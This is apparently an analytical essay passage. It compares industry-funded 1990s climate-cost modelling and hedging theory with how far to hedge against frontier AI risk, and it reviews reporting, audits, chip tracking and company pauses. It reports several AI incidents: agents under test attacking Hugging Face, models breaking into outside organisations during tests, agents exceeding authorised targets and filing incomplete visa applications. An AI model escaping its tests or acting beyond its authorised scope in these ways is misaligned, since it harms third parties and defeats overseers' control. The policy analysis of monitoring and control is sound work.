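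Franta's main subject is Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that the petroleum institute and other industry groups hired repeatedly from 1991. Much of his evidence comes from the congressional record, press reports and advertisements of the time, and he also interviewed Paul Bernstein, one of the firm's economists. Franta discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits. His quotations are easy to check, but his choice of them may reflect the side he worked for.

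The firm's studies estimated the cost of cutting emissions but put no value on the warming avoided. Its 1997 model cut emissions mainly by reducing energy use, and assumed that carbon-free energy would always cost six times as much as fossil energy, or four times in a more optimistic version. Under those assumptions, holding emissions at 1990 levels or 10% below them required a carbon price of $200 to $350 per ton in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030. American energy emissions fell below their 1990 level in 2020 and were still below it in 2024, without a national carbon price. The drop came a decade later than the proposals required, and cheap natural gas caused much of it, but it is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that technology would never improve.

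The results became more alarming as people repeated them. Montgomery's 1991 study found that a 20% cut in emissions would require a $200-per-ton tax and lower national output by 1.7% by 2020. The next year, William O'Keefe of the petroleum institute wrote to the *New York Times* that merely keeping emissions from rising could require such a tax and reduce output by 2% in the late 1990s. He described Charles River Associates as an economics research organisation and did not mention that his institute had paid for the study.

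Hagel told the Senate in 1997 that, by the firm's estimate, holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by 1% a year, rising to 3%. An advertisement by the oil company Mobil put the losses at $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030. In an economy growing by 2% a year, those losses would be about 1% of output in 2010 and 3% in 2030. Hagel seems to have mistaken a reduction in output for a reduction in its growth rate. If growth had been one percentage point lower every year from 1997, the economy would have been about 12% smaller by 2010.

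Opponents of climate bills kept citing the firm in Congress until at least 2015. To justify leaving the Paris Agreement in 2017, President Donald Trump used a report by Montgomery, Bernstein and others, who were by then at another firm.

Bernstein now regrets part of this. He told Franta that he thought the economic analysis was sound but "just talked about the costs". In his view, such models can compare ways of reaching the same target but cannot show that a country should do nothing. He also thought the petroleum institute knew what kind of result it would get.

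Franta (2017) had made the same accusation earlier, in an opinion article that called the two economists "co-opted scholars", and Montgomery rejected it in a newspaper column. He found it absurd that two people could have held back climate policy for 25 years, and pointed instead to Congress, where a minority can block legislation, and to the difficulty of enforcing any global treaty. He said that he had never denied the scientific basis for concern, and that his 1991 study had concluded that a carbon tax would work better than fuel economy standards. He also argued that he and his colleagues had not ignored any benefits of Kyoto, because it would have had no detectable effect on warming for decades.

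Montgomery's last argument would also rule out the cuts in the seven hedges, because no single decade of cuts has a detectable effect on temperature. In the models, those cuts were justified by the harm from each ton, however small its share of the total. His argument about Kyoto's cost is stronger. Nordhaus's main estimate of the harm in 1991 was $7.33 per ton of carbon, so counting the benefits would not have justified a policy that cost $200 per ton. For the BTU tax, at $10 to $30 per ton, the costs and benefits were of similar size, so a study that left out the benefits could not show whether the tax was worthwhile.

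Montgomery also defended the assumption that clean energy would never compete with fossil fuels, citing a government forecast that wind and solar power would still cost more than gas in 2022. New wind and solar plants have since become cheaper than new gas plants in many places, at least before counting the cost of the backup that he rightly said they need.

The firm's work was not far outside the mainstream either. In 1991, the US Department of Energy put the tax needed for a 20% cut at $500 per ton, more than twice Montgomery's figure. In four models from a later Stanford comparison, cuts of that size could cost rich countries several percent of their output, but flexibility about where and when to cut could save more than 80% of the cost. Bernstein noted that his firm's models resembled those of MIT's climate programme, and that both groups took part in the Stanford forum. Fossil fuel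 companies helped fund the forum and the MIT programme. Grist described Montgomery as a respected economist whose group consistently produced relatively pessimistic results.

### Advice ignored, or an excuse for delay

Each description fits part of the record. The moderate advice included a tax, and the oil industry fought even a moderate one in 1993. The petroleum institute relied on models that had no damage function and so could not calculate a hedge. On this evidence, the main argument against action did not come from the hedging models. Franta shows that politicians used the industry's numbers, but he cannot show how they would have voted without them. The 95–0 vote also reflected the exemption for developing countries, which senators from both parties disliked.

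People who wanted no emissions cuts could still use the modellers' case for later ones. In 1997, Charles River Associates wrote in a study for American car makers that emissions did not need to leave their existing path until well after 2010. That claim alone is close to the technical case for delay, which some leading modellers supported. But the firm added that emissions could keep rising until 2020 even if the world decided to hold carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, a level the air had already passed.

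Modellers tried to prevent this misreading. Manne and Schmalensee both wrote that the case for small early cuts was not a case for doing nothing. Schmalensee also saw that no single planner existed to follow the modellers' advice. Real governments decided on each part of the package separately. A tax needed a majority in Congress and research needed money every year, but emissions could grow without either.

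Wagner notes in *Is it economists' fault?* that critics have often blamed Nordhaus's model for producing recommended carbon prices that are too low. The criticism is fair for the early versions, whose damage estimates were low, but even their recommended price was higher than what almost every government charged at the time.

The same confusion persists in the Department of Energy's 2025 review. DOE (2025) claims that most climate economists recommend that humanity "just wait-and-see", and it cites the findings of integrated assessment models as the best example of mainstream economics. By then, the recommended carbon price in the leading model of that kind was about twelve times the average the world was paying.

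## Do the climate models' assumptions hold for frontier AI?

Small hedges were optimal in the climate models of the 1990s partly because of the models' assumptions about time, information, politics and damage. The table shows seven of those assumptions, whether each holds for frontier AI, and how the best hedge changes where it doesn't.

| Assumption | Does it hold for frontier AI? | Effect on the best hedge |
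|---|---|---|
| One decade changes little | No, abilities change greatly within two years | Larger and earlier |
| Clear news arrives free, on a known date, before the damage | Not for rare catastrophes, partly for everyday failures | Larger against catastrophes, smaller against everyday failures |
| Society can change course abruptly | Partly: stopping is quick, but building safeguards is slow | Smaller for restraint, larger for safety research |
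| One planner decides | No, though there are few developers | Smaller for a developer acting alone, but not for all together |
| Damage is finite and has a price | It is finite, but nobody can price it well | Larger, by an unknown amount |
| People agree on the probabilities | No | Often larger than for someone who thinks the risk is low |
| Delay costs only money | No, it may also cost lives | Smaller for measures that slow AI down |

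### One decade changes little

In the climate models, a short delay costs little because a few years of emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air. The extra carbon dioxide that people had added by 1990 took about another 35 years to double.

AI abilities have grown much faster. METR, a non-profit, tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. It reports each system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a doubling every 4.7 months.

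The 12-hour figure is very uncertain (METR's interval is 5 to 66 hours) because the system solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. But even the low end implies a doubling every 5.6 months, and the high end implies one every 3.5 months, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with climate.

Whether the tasks resemble real work matters more. METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer marks every answer, no task involves working with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*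 (2026) reports that when AI systems had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with records of real research inside AI companies. In that research, AI systems reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If task lengths grew equally fast on benchmarks and in real research, a 33-fold gap would amount to about two years of progress, but Naam finds that they grow much more slowly in real research.

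At lower success rates, though, progress on real work has also been fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that systems' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Systems therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. These are the company's own estimates.

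The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. A single score is a poor guide to danger if the danger depends on one ability.

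These measures show how much can change while people wait, though not how harmful a system is. If task horizons double every five to seven months, systems will be able to do tasks 10 to 30 times as long after two years, a delay the climate models treat as trivial. A planner who expects such growth has to prepare earlier.

### Clear news arrives in time

The seven climate teams assumed that the planner would learn the truth around 2020, at no cost and before most of the damage occurred. That usually makes a small first step safer. Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024) found in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* that when learning comes late and changing course is expensive, the cheapest strategy is to invest more aggressively at the start.

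Nobody knows when the equivalent news about AI will arrive. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute defines this as a system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus, using a different definition, gave 2032. That autumn, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

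Getting new information also takes work, and it may not settle the question. Anthropic promised to take certain precautions by the time its AI was speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

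METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. In the climate models' terms, the planner may already have passed the threshold while the measurements are still in dispute.

News can also come after the damage, as it did in two cases reported in July 2026. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents it was testing (AI systems that act with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant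 to keep them isolated from each other. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the break-ins dating back to April.

These incidents are also evidence that AI developers can learn quickly. OpenAI built a new test of whether a system facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra, released less than two months after the attack, never did. Climate scientists have to wait decades for comparable evidence from the temperature record.

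But a system can pass the test introduced after one accident and still fail a different one. The Next Web reported in September that in UK government simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

Fast feedback helps more when small accidents come before large ones. Suppose one type of fault causes ten small accidents for every catastrophe, in random order. There is a 91% chance that a small accident comes first, and developers who then fix the fault avoid the catastrophe. If half of all dangerous faults produce no small accidents, perhaps because they only appear when a system has real power, the chance of a warning falls to 45%. Waiting for incidents is a reasonable way to deal with common failures, but not with faults that produce no small accidents.

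### Society can change course abruptly

In Yohe's model, the world had little reason to prepare because it could cut emissions quickly after bad news. In practice, long-lived power plants and buildings make quick cuts difficult. The assumption of a quick response may fit AI better than it fits climate, at least where the response is to stop.

A developer that runs a system on its own computers can switch it off the same day, and OpenAI paused some training after the July attack. Carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles, as well as boilers and factories, whereas perhaps a dozen companies can train the most capable AI systems. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they depend on, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Governments that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have few places to monitor.

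That advantage could shrink. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to copy. Switching off a system also becomes more expensive as businesses and hospitals build their work around it, just as closing coal plants does when an economy depends on them. If computing gets cheaper, a method that only a dozen companies can afford today may be affordable for hundreds in a few years.

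Stopping also differs from making AI safe enough to continue. If a safeguard needs six years of work at an ordinary pace and the dangerous system arrives in two, researchers have to work three times as fast. In the formula of Ha-Duong and his co-authors, the yearly cost of a transition rises with the square of its speed, so each year costs nine times as much. Because the work takes a third as long, the total cost triples. Work that has to happen in sequence may be impossible to speed up at any price.

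OpenAI's experience gives some evidence of how fast a company can redirect its people. Its documented safety and alignment work grew by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the July incident. Some of the increase came from hiring and some from researchers moving from other work. Moving experienced people is quick, but a company can only do it until it runs out of suitable staff.

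This assumption therefore affects the hedge in two opposing ways. If governments keep the ability to stop AI quickly, they can restrain it less now. But they still need to start the slow safety research early, because if they paused AI without that research, they could only keep extending the pause.

### One planner decides

The climate models have a single planner who counts everyone's costs and benefits. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examines what separate countries would do instead. One example has twenty identical countries. Each unit of emissions cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. Catastrophe follows unless the countries cut a total of 600 units, an average of 30 each.

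Suppose the catastrophe would cost each country 500. If the others all cut 30 units, a country that cuts only 1 saves 449.5 but loses 529, because it causes the catastrophe and a little more ordinary warming. It will therefore cut 30 units voluntarily. But if every country cuts only 1 unit, none can prevent the catastrophe alone, so that outcome is stable too. The countries need a treaty to make sure they all aim for the better outcome. Economists call this a coordination problem, and treaties are good at solving it. In Barrett's example, coordination is enough whenever the catastrophe would cost each country more than about 420.

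An unknown threshold changes the incentives. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1,200, its average is still 600, but the best joint plan is now for each country to cut about 28 units, which gives a 47% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. If the others follow the plan, a country that cuts only 1.4 units saves about 400 and loses only 38, because it raises the risk by little more than two percentage points. Every country has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, catastrophe is 98% likely.

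That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by cutting little whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all cut more. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't have this effect in Barrett's model, where countries act on the average loss.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory on people in a laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups were almost certain to avoid a known threshold, even if they didn't know how much they would lose by crossing it, but they cooperated less when they didn't know where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg later varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around the point where the theory predicts cooperation will fail.

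Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system could cause a catastrophe, so Barrett's result suggests that fear of one will not be enough to stop developers and governments from racing. Rivalry may also be stronger than in his model, where a country that breaks its promise takes nothing from the others. An AI developer that slows down can lose customers and staff to a competitor, and a government may fear losing a military advantage.

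The lead at stake can be very small. According to Naam, about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. At four to five months per doubling, Astra's two-point lead over Fable amounted to about two months.

Restraint by one developer therefore reduces risk less than a planner would expect. Suppose five equal developers each contribute a fifth of the risk. If one stops and the others don't change, the risk falls by 20%. But if the other four each expand by a quarter to take over its business, the risk doesn't fall at all. A company acting alone may therefore be right to hedge only a little, even when all five should hedge heavily together.

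Cooperation on frontier AI is also easier because it needs few participants, whereas almost 200 countries have to share the work of cutting emissions. In Barrett's model, a treaty can achieve full cooperation among up to three countries even without a known threshold. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most frontier development if each could check what the other was doing.

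Research that narrows the possible range of the danger threshold would tell each developer when to stop. Barrett's result implies that it might also turn the dilemma back into a coordination problem, which governments are better at solving.

### Damage is finite and has a price

Even in the extreme case of Yohe's 1996 exercise, the loss was a limited share of world output, which a planner can weigh against the cost of preventing it. But as Barrett explains, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite if the probability of ever larger catastrophes does not fall faster than the losses grow.

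For example, suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of one in 10, a loss of 100 one in 100, a loss of 1,000 one in 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probabilities are instead one in 20, one in 400, one in 8,000 and so on, the possibilities add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1. We can hardly distinguish these two cases using data on rare events.

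Kenneth Arrow objected that Weitzman's assumption implies that people would pay any amount to reduce their own risk of death, which they obviously wouldn't. Nordhaus argued that the world could avoid any conceivable climate catastrophe if enough countries acted together. Nordhaus's argument is weaker for AI if the harm comes too suddenly for countries to respond together.

Human extinction is the largest loss that people usually discuss in connection with AI, so it caps the series. The cap is very high and depends mostly on the moral question of whether to count only people now alive or also everyone who might live later. The loss is therefore finite, but nobody can put a price on it that most others would accept. This favours a larger hedge than the climate damage functions would, but doesn't determine how much larger. An infinite loss would be useless as a guide because it would justify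 any expense to avoid any risk, including risks that slower AI progress might worsen.

### People agree on the probabilities

The Stanford comparison could give one answer because all seven teams used the same probability, 0.25%. People who disagree about AI have no shared figure. Mowshowitz thinks rapid self-improvement would be likely to kill everyone, while Naam thinks the charts used to predict it are badly misleading. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, describes a similar clash over climate policy as "dueling certitudes", in which each side makes firm predictions from assumptions that the other rejects.

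In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes compared two fixed climate policies, "Do-a-Little" and "Emissions-Stabilization", with an adaptive policy that changed in response to observations. They tested all three across a large range of possible futures, including abrupt climate change and breakthroughs that made emissions cuts much cheaper. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions were right but could fail severely elsewhere. The adaptive policy avoided the large errors, which they said was no surprise.

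An adaptive policy, though, needs something to observe and a way to respond to it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warned that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive, and recommended testing strategies against many plausible futures to find where they fail.

Manski prefers a rule called minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines the regret of an action as the gap between its result and the best result possible in the true state of the world. The planner finds the largest regret each action could cause and chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

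In the earlier example, the world will need to cut either 10 units or none, and late cuts cost the same as early ones. A planner who cuts a units now has a regret of a² if no cuts prove necessary, and a² + (10 − a)² − 50 if they do, because the best plan for that case costs 50. Under minimax regret, the planner would cut 2.93 units, which makes the two regrets equal. A planner who minimized expected cost, assuming a 20% probability that cuts will be needed, would cut 1.67 units, and one who minimized the worst possible cost would cut 5.

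The rule sets the early cut at 2.93 units whether the planner puts the chance of danger at one in 400 or one in two. This is useful when people can't agree on a probability, but a weakness when they have good evidence that the danger is unlikely. The early cut also depends on which states the planner includes. Adding a state in which the world needs to cut 20 units doubles the early cut to 5.86, however unlikely that state is.

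*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes a related criticism of work by Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio. They assumed that one of six climate models was correct, although many others exist and all six may be wrong. This problem is worse for AI, since researchers at least agree on most of the physics behind climate models.

A method that doesn't use probabilities can still give a firm recommendation. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to 100 versions of the climate problem and favours faster cuts. That result doesn't hold in every case. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, study when and why greater concern about uncertainty justifies more proactive policy. For AI, minimax regret would also have to include the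 regret of having held back a technology that turned out to be harmless and very useful.

### Delay costs only money

The climate models measure the cost of cutting emissions as lost output, which a richer society can partly make up later. Burning less coal even saves lives immediately by making the air cleaner. Slowing AI down could lead to more deaths if it delayed better treatments for disease.

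About 60 million people die each year. If future AI systems would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. If they would raise world output by 10%, a year of delay would cost a tenth of one year's output. Nordhaus estimated that halving emissions would cost about 1% of output. The assumed 1% fall in deaths and 10% rise in output are illustrations, since nobody knows how large the benefits will be. Some economists have built models that weigh such benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

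These losses fall more heavily on some people than on others. A delay postpones the extra income, but someone who dies before a treatment exists never benefits from it. Manski makes a related criticism of climate models, including his own, which measure welfare by total world output and so ignore how that output is distributed. A poor or seriously ill person may lose much more from a delay than the average person.

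The harm from delay is a reason for a smaller hedge only if the hedge causes delay. Better security, research on safeguards and tests that run alongside development may slow AI very little. Even during a pause in training more capable systems, doctors and scientists could go on finding uses for the existing ones. The loss from a pause is therefore what the postponed systems could have done beyond what today's can, and it is largest if they would have been both safe and much better at medical research.

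## What would a near-term hedge on frontier AI contain?

Most of a near-term hedge on frontier AI would prepare for a later change of course. Economists value such measures, known as optionality-preserving policies, mainly because they keep a later choice possible or cheap. A measure belongs in the hedge if it passes three tests:

1. It costs little if the risk proves small.
2. It lowers the catch-up cost, or keeps a choice open, if the risk proves large.
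3. It has to be in place before anyone needs it.

The ten-unit example shows how much the second test can matter. With a 20% chance of the bad state, reducing the catch-up cost from 10 to 1 lowers the expected cost of the best plan from 66.7 to 16.7, so a measure that does this is worth 50 to a planner. If the chance is one in 400, it is still worth 2.2. At 20%, the measure also reduces the best early cut from 6.67 units to 1.67, so a society that prepares well can cut less now.

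The third test identifies which safeguards people need to start building before a clear warning arrives. If the warning comes six months before the harm, people can wait for it before starting a safeguard that takes three months to build, but waiting to start one that takes 18 months would leave them unprotected for a year after the harm begins.

### From the climate package to AI

The modellers' package included research, energy savings and readiness to change course, and each has a counterpart in AI. Climate observation corresponds to testing AI systems and reporting incidents, and the search for cheaper clean energy corresponds to safety research. Protecting AI systems from theft resembles saving energy, because companies recover part of the cost. Readiness to change course would require a legal power to order a halt, ways to check that rivals are keeping an agreement, and commitments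 that take effect when AI systems reach a stated capability.

The carbon price has no real counterpart in AI. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, and a government can calculate emissions from fuel sales. AI has no such unit. Governments could tax computing power, but the same amount of computing can produce a system that designs medicines or one that breaks into banks. The tax would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the tax on reaching it would fall to a ninth of the original amount after two years.

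Governments could instead make developers pay for harm after it happens, but that works badly for the largest losses because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's stock market value at about $1.3 trillion. If one of its systems had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $13 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $13 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be only $1.3 billion.

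*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has considered two other ways to slow AI down. One limits the computing power that companies use for AI research, and the other blocks new models until their safeguards are good enough. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. It comes closest to the incentive that a carbon price creates, but a regulator would still have to judge each model's safeguards.

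Without a price, governments have to choose measures one by one. The table applies the three tests to seven of them.

| Measure | Cost if the risk is small | Benefit if the risk is large | Why it must start early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs and incidents | Staff time, less secrecy | Earlier warning | Nobody can report what they did not record |
| Independent evaluation and audit | Fees, some delay | Finds faults that a company missed or hid | Auditors need training and access |
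| Protection against theft | Slower research, partly repaid | Keeps a halt effective | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Chip tracking | Extra hardware, less privacy | Lets rivals check an agreement | Untracked chips remain in use for years |
| Power to order a halt | Staff, risk of abuse | Stops dangerous training or release | Laws and expertise take time |
| Conditional commitments | Very little | Stops rivals from racing past a danger point | Agreement is harder once one side is ahead |
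| Safety research | Salaries and computing | Makes it safer to continue | Some experiments depend on earlier ones |

A long halt beginning now would fail the first test, because people would lose a great deal if the risk proved small.

### Reporting

Reports of large training runs show a government who is building the most capable systems, and incident reports show when those systems misbehave. Companies need records to produce either kind of report. For example, Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

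The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and to report serious incidents involving the most capable ones. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

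The Commission still lacks an overview of incidents. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies do report incidents, but that she had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report therefore achieves little unless companies also monitor their systems.

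Lawyers also disagree about how far the law reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But a Commission official told reporters that the act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). By October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

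In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states have since passed their own rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A White House proposal would override state AI laws, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

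Trump's AI task force is considering a national duty to report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes an incident such reports might cover. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

### Evaluation and audit

Companies write their own incident reports, so someone else needs to check them. Outside evaluators can test a company's systems and examine how its staff handle risk. They can also supply the evidence for ordering or lifting a halt.

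Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming their risk reports. As evidence, he notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

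Testing can cause accidents too. Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's models were running without safeguards during the three break-ins. The company has since built a filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

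Illinois has taken up independent audits in SB 315, and the federal government has sought voluntary ones. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a light regulatory approach. In early December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and aim for a first meeting of their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

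Each company hires its own auditor under the accord, and an auditor may hesitate to offend a client. A bad audit also carries no legal penalty.

Preparation of this kind can replace action, as voluntary climate programmes did in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports a similar complaint from Democrats in Congress, who argue that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards. One remedy is to give each preparation a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The accord's deadlines let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor. A law could go further and bar a company without an auditor from releasing a new frontier model.

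### Protecting models from theft

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which a thief can copy like any other files. The thief can then run the model without its safeguards, and an order to the developer to stop would not affect the copy.

Theft would also remove the lead that a pause depends on. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei thinks American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A country nine months ahead could pause for six months and still be ahead, unless a rival had stolen its latest model.

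Security slows researchers down, but it also protects a company's investment, so companies have a reason to pay for some of it themselves. They will probably pay for too little, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In August, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work. OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. These measures make it harder for models to get out and for thieves to get in, but they don't address models whose developers publish the weights.

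### Tracking chips and checking an agreement

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, but warns that a government might secretly break an agreement. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could use a register of the chips' owners and locations to decide where to look for violations.

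Inspectors can tell roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a computer at a known location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. If a company secretly used 5% of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who could tell what any one chip was doing would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved by checking 60 at random.

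This fails if the company uses unregistered chips. If the total number of chips ever sold doubles each year, a register that starts today will cover three quarters of them in two years. A register that starts late can therefore still cover most chips, but the remaining quarter could be enough for a secret project.

The hardware need not cost much. An extra $100 would add about 0.3% to the price of a $30,000 chip. Owners might worry more about their privacy, or about hackers exploiting the tracking, than about the price.

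Governments have only begun to build such a system. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three American bills on chips. The 2025 version of one of them, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. The White House has also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline may build trust, but governments cannot use it to verify what a data centre is training.

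### Company pauses and the power to order a halt

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work. These pauses are the best evidence of whether a developer can slow down and what it loses by doing so.

| Company and month | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and some training | Several weeks |
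| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Incidents led to the first three. In August, OpenAI also moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It used the September pause to find and fix ways out of its research systems, then resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Amodei said that no incident prompted the six-week training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

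Developers can therefore stop part of their work within days. Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly, and one way to measure their effect is by lost time. If METR's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, six weeks is about three tenths of a doubling and 11 days is less than a tenth. But leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so losing six weeks can erase much of a lead.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. This is weak evidence that delay costs little, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far below their first-day peak.

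Competitors kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies also chose these pauses and could end them at any time, so we can learn little from them about a long halt, or one that a government imposes on an unwilling company.

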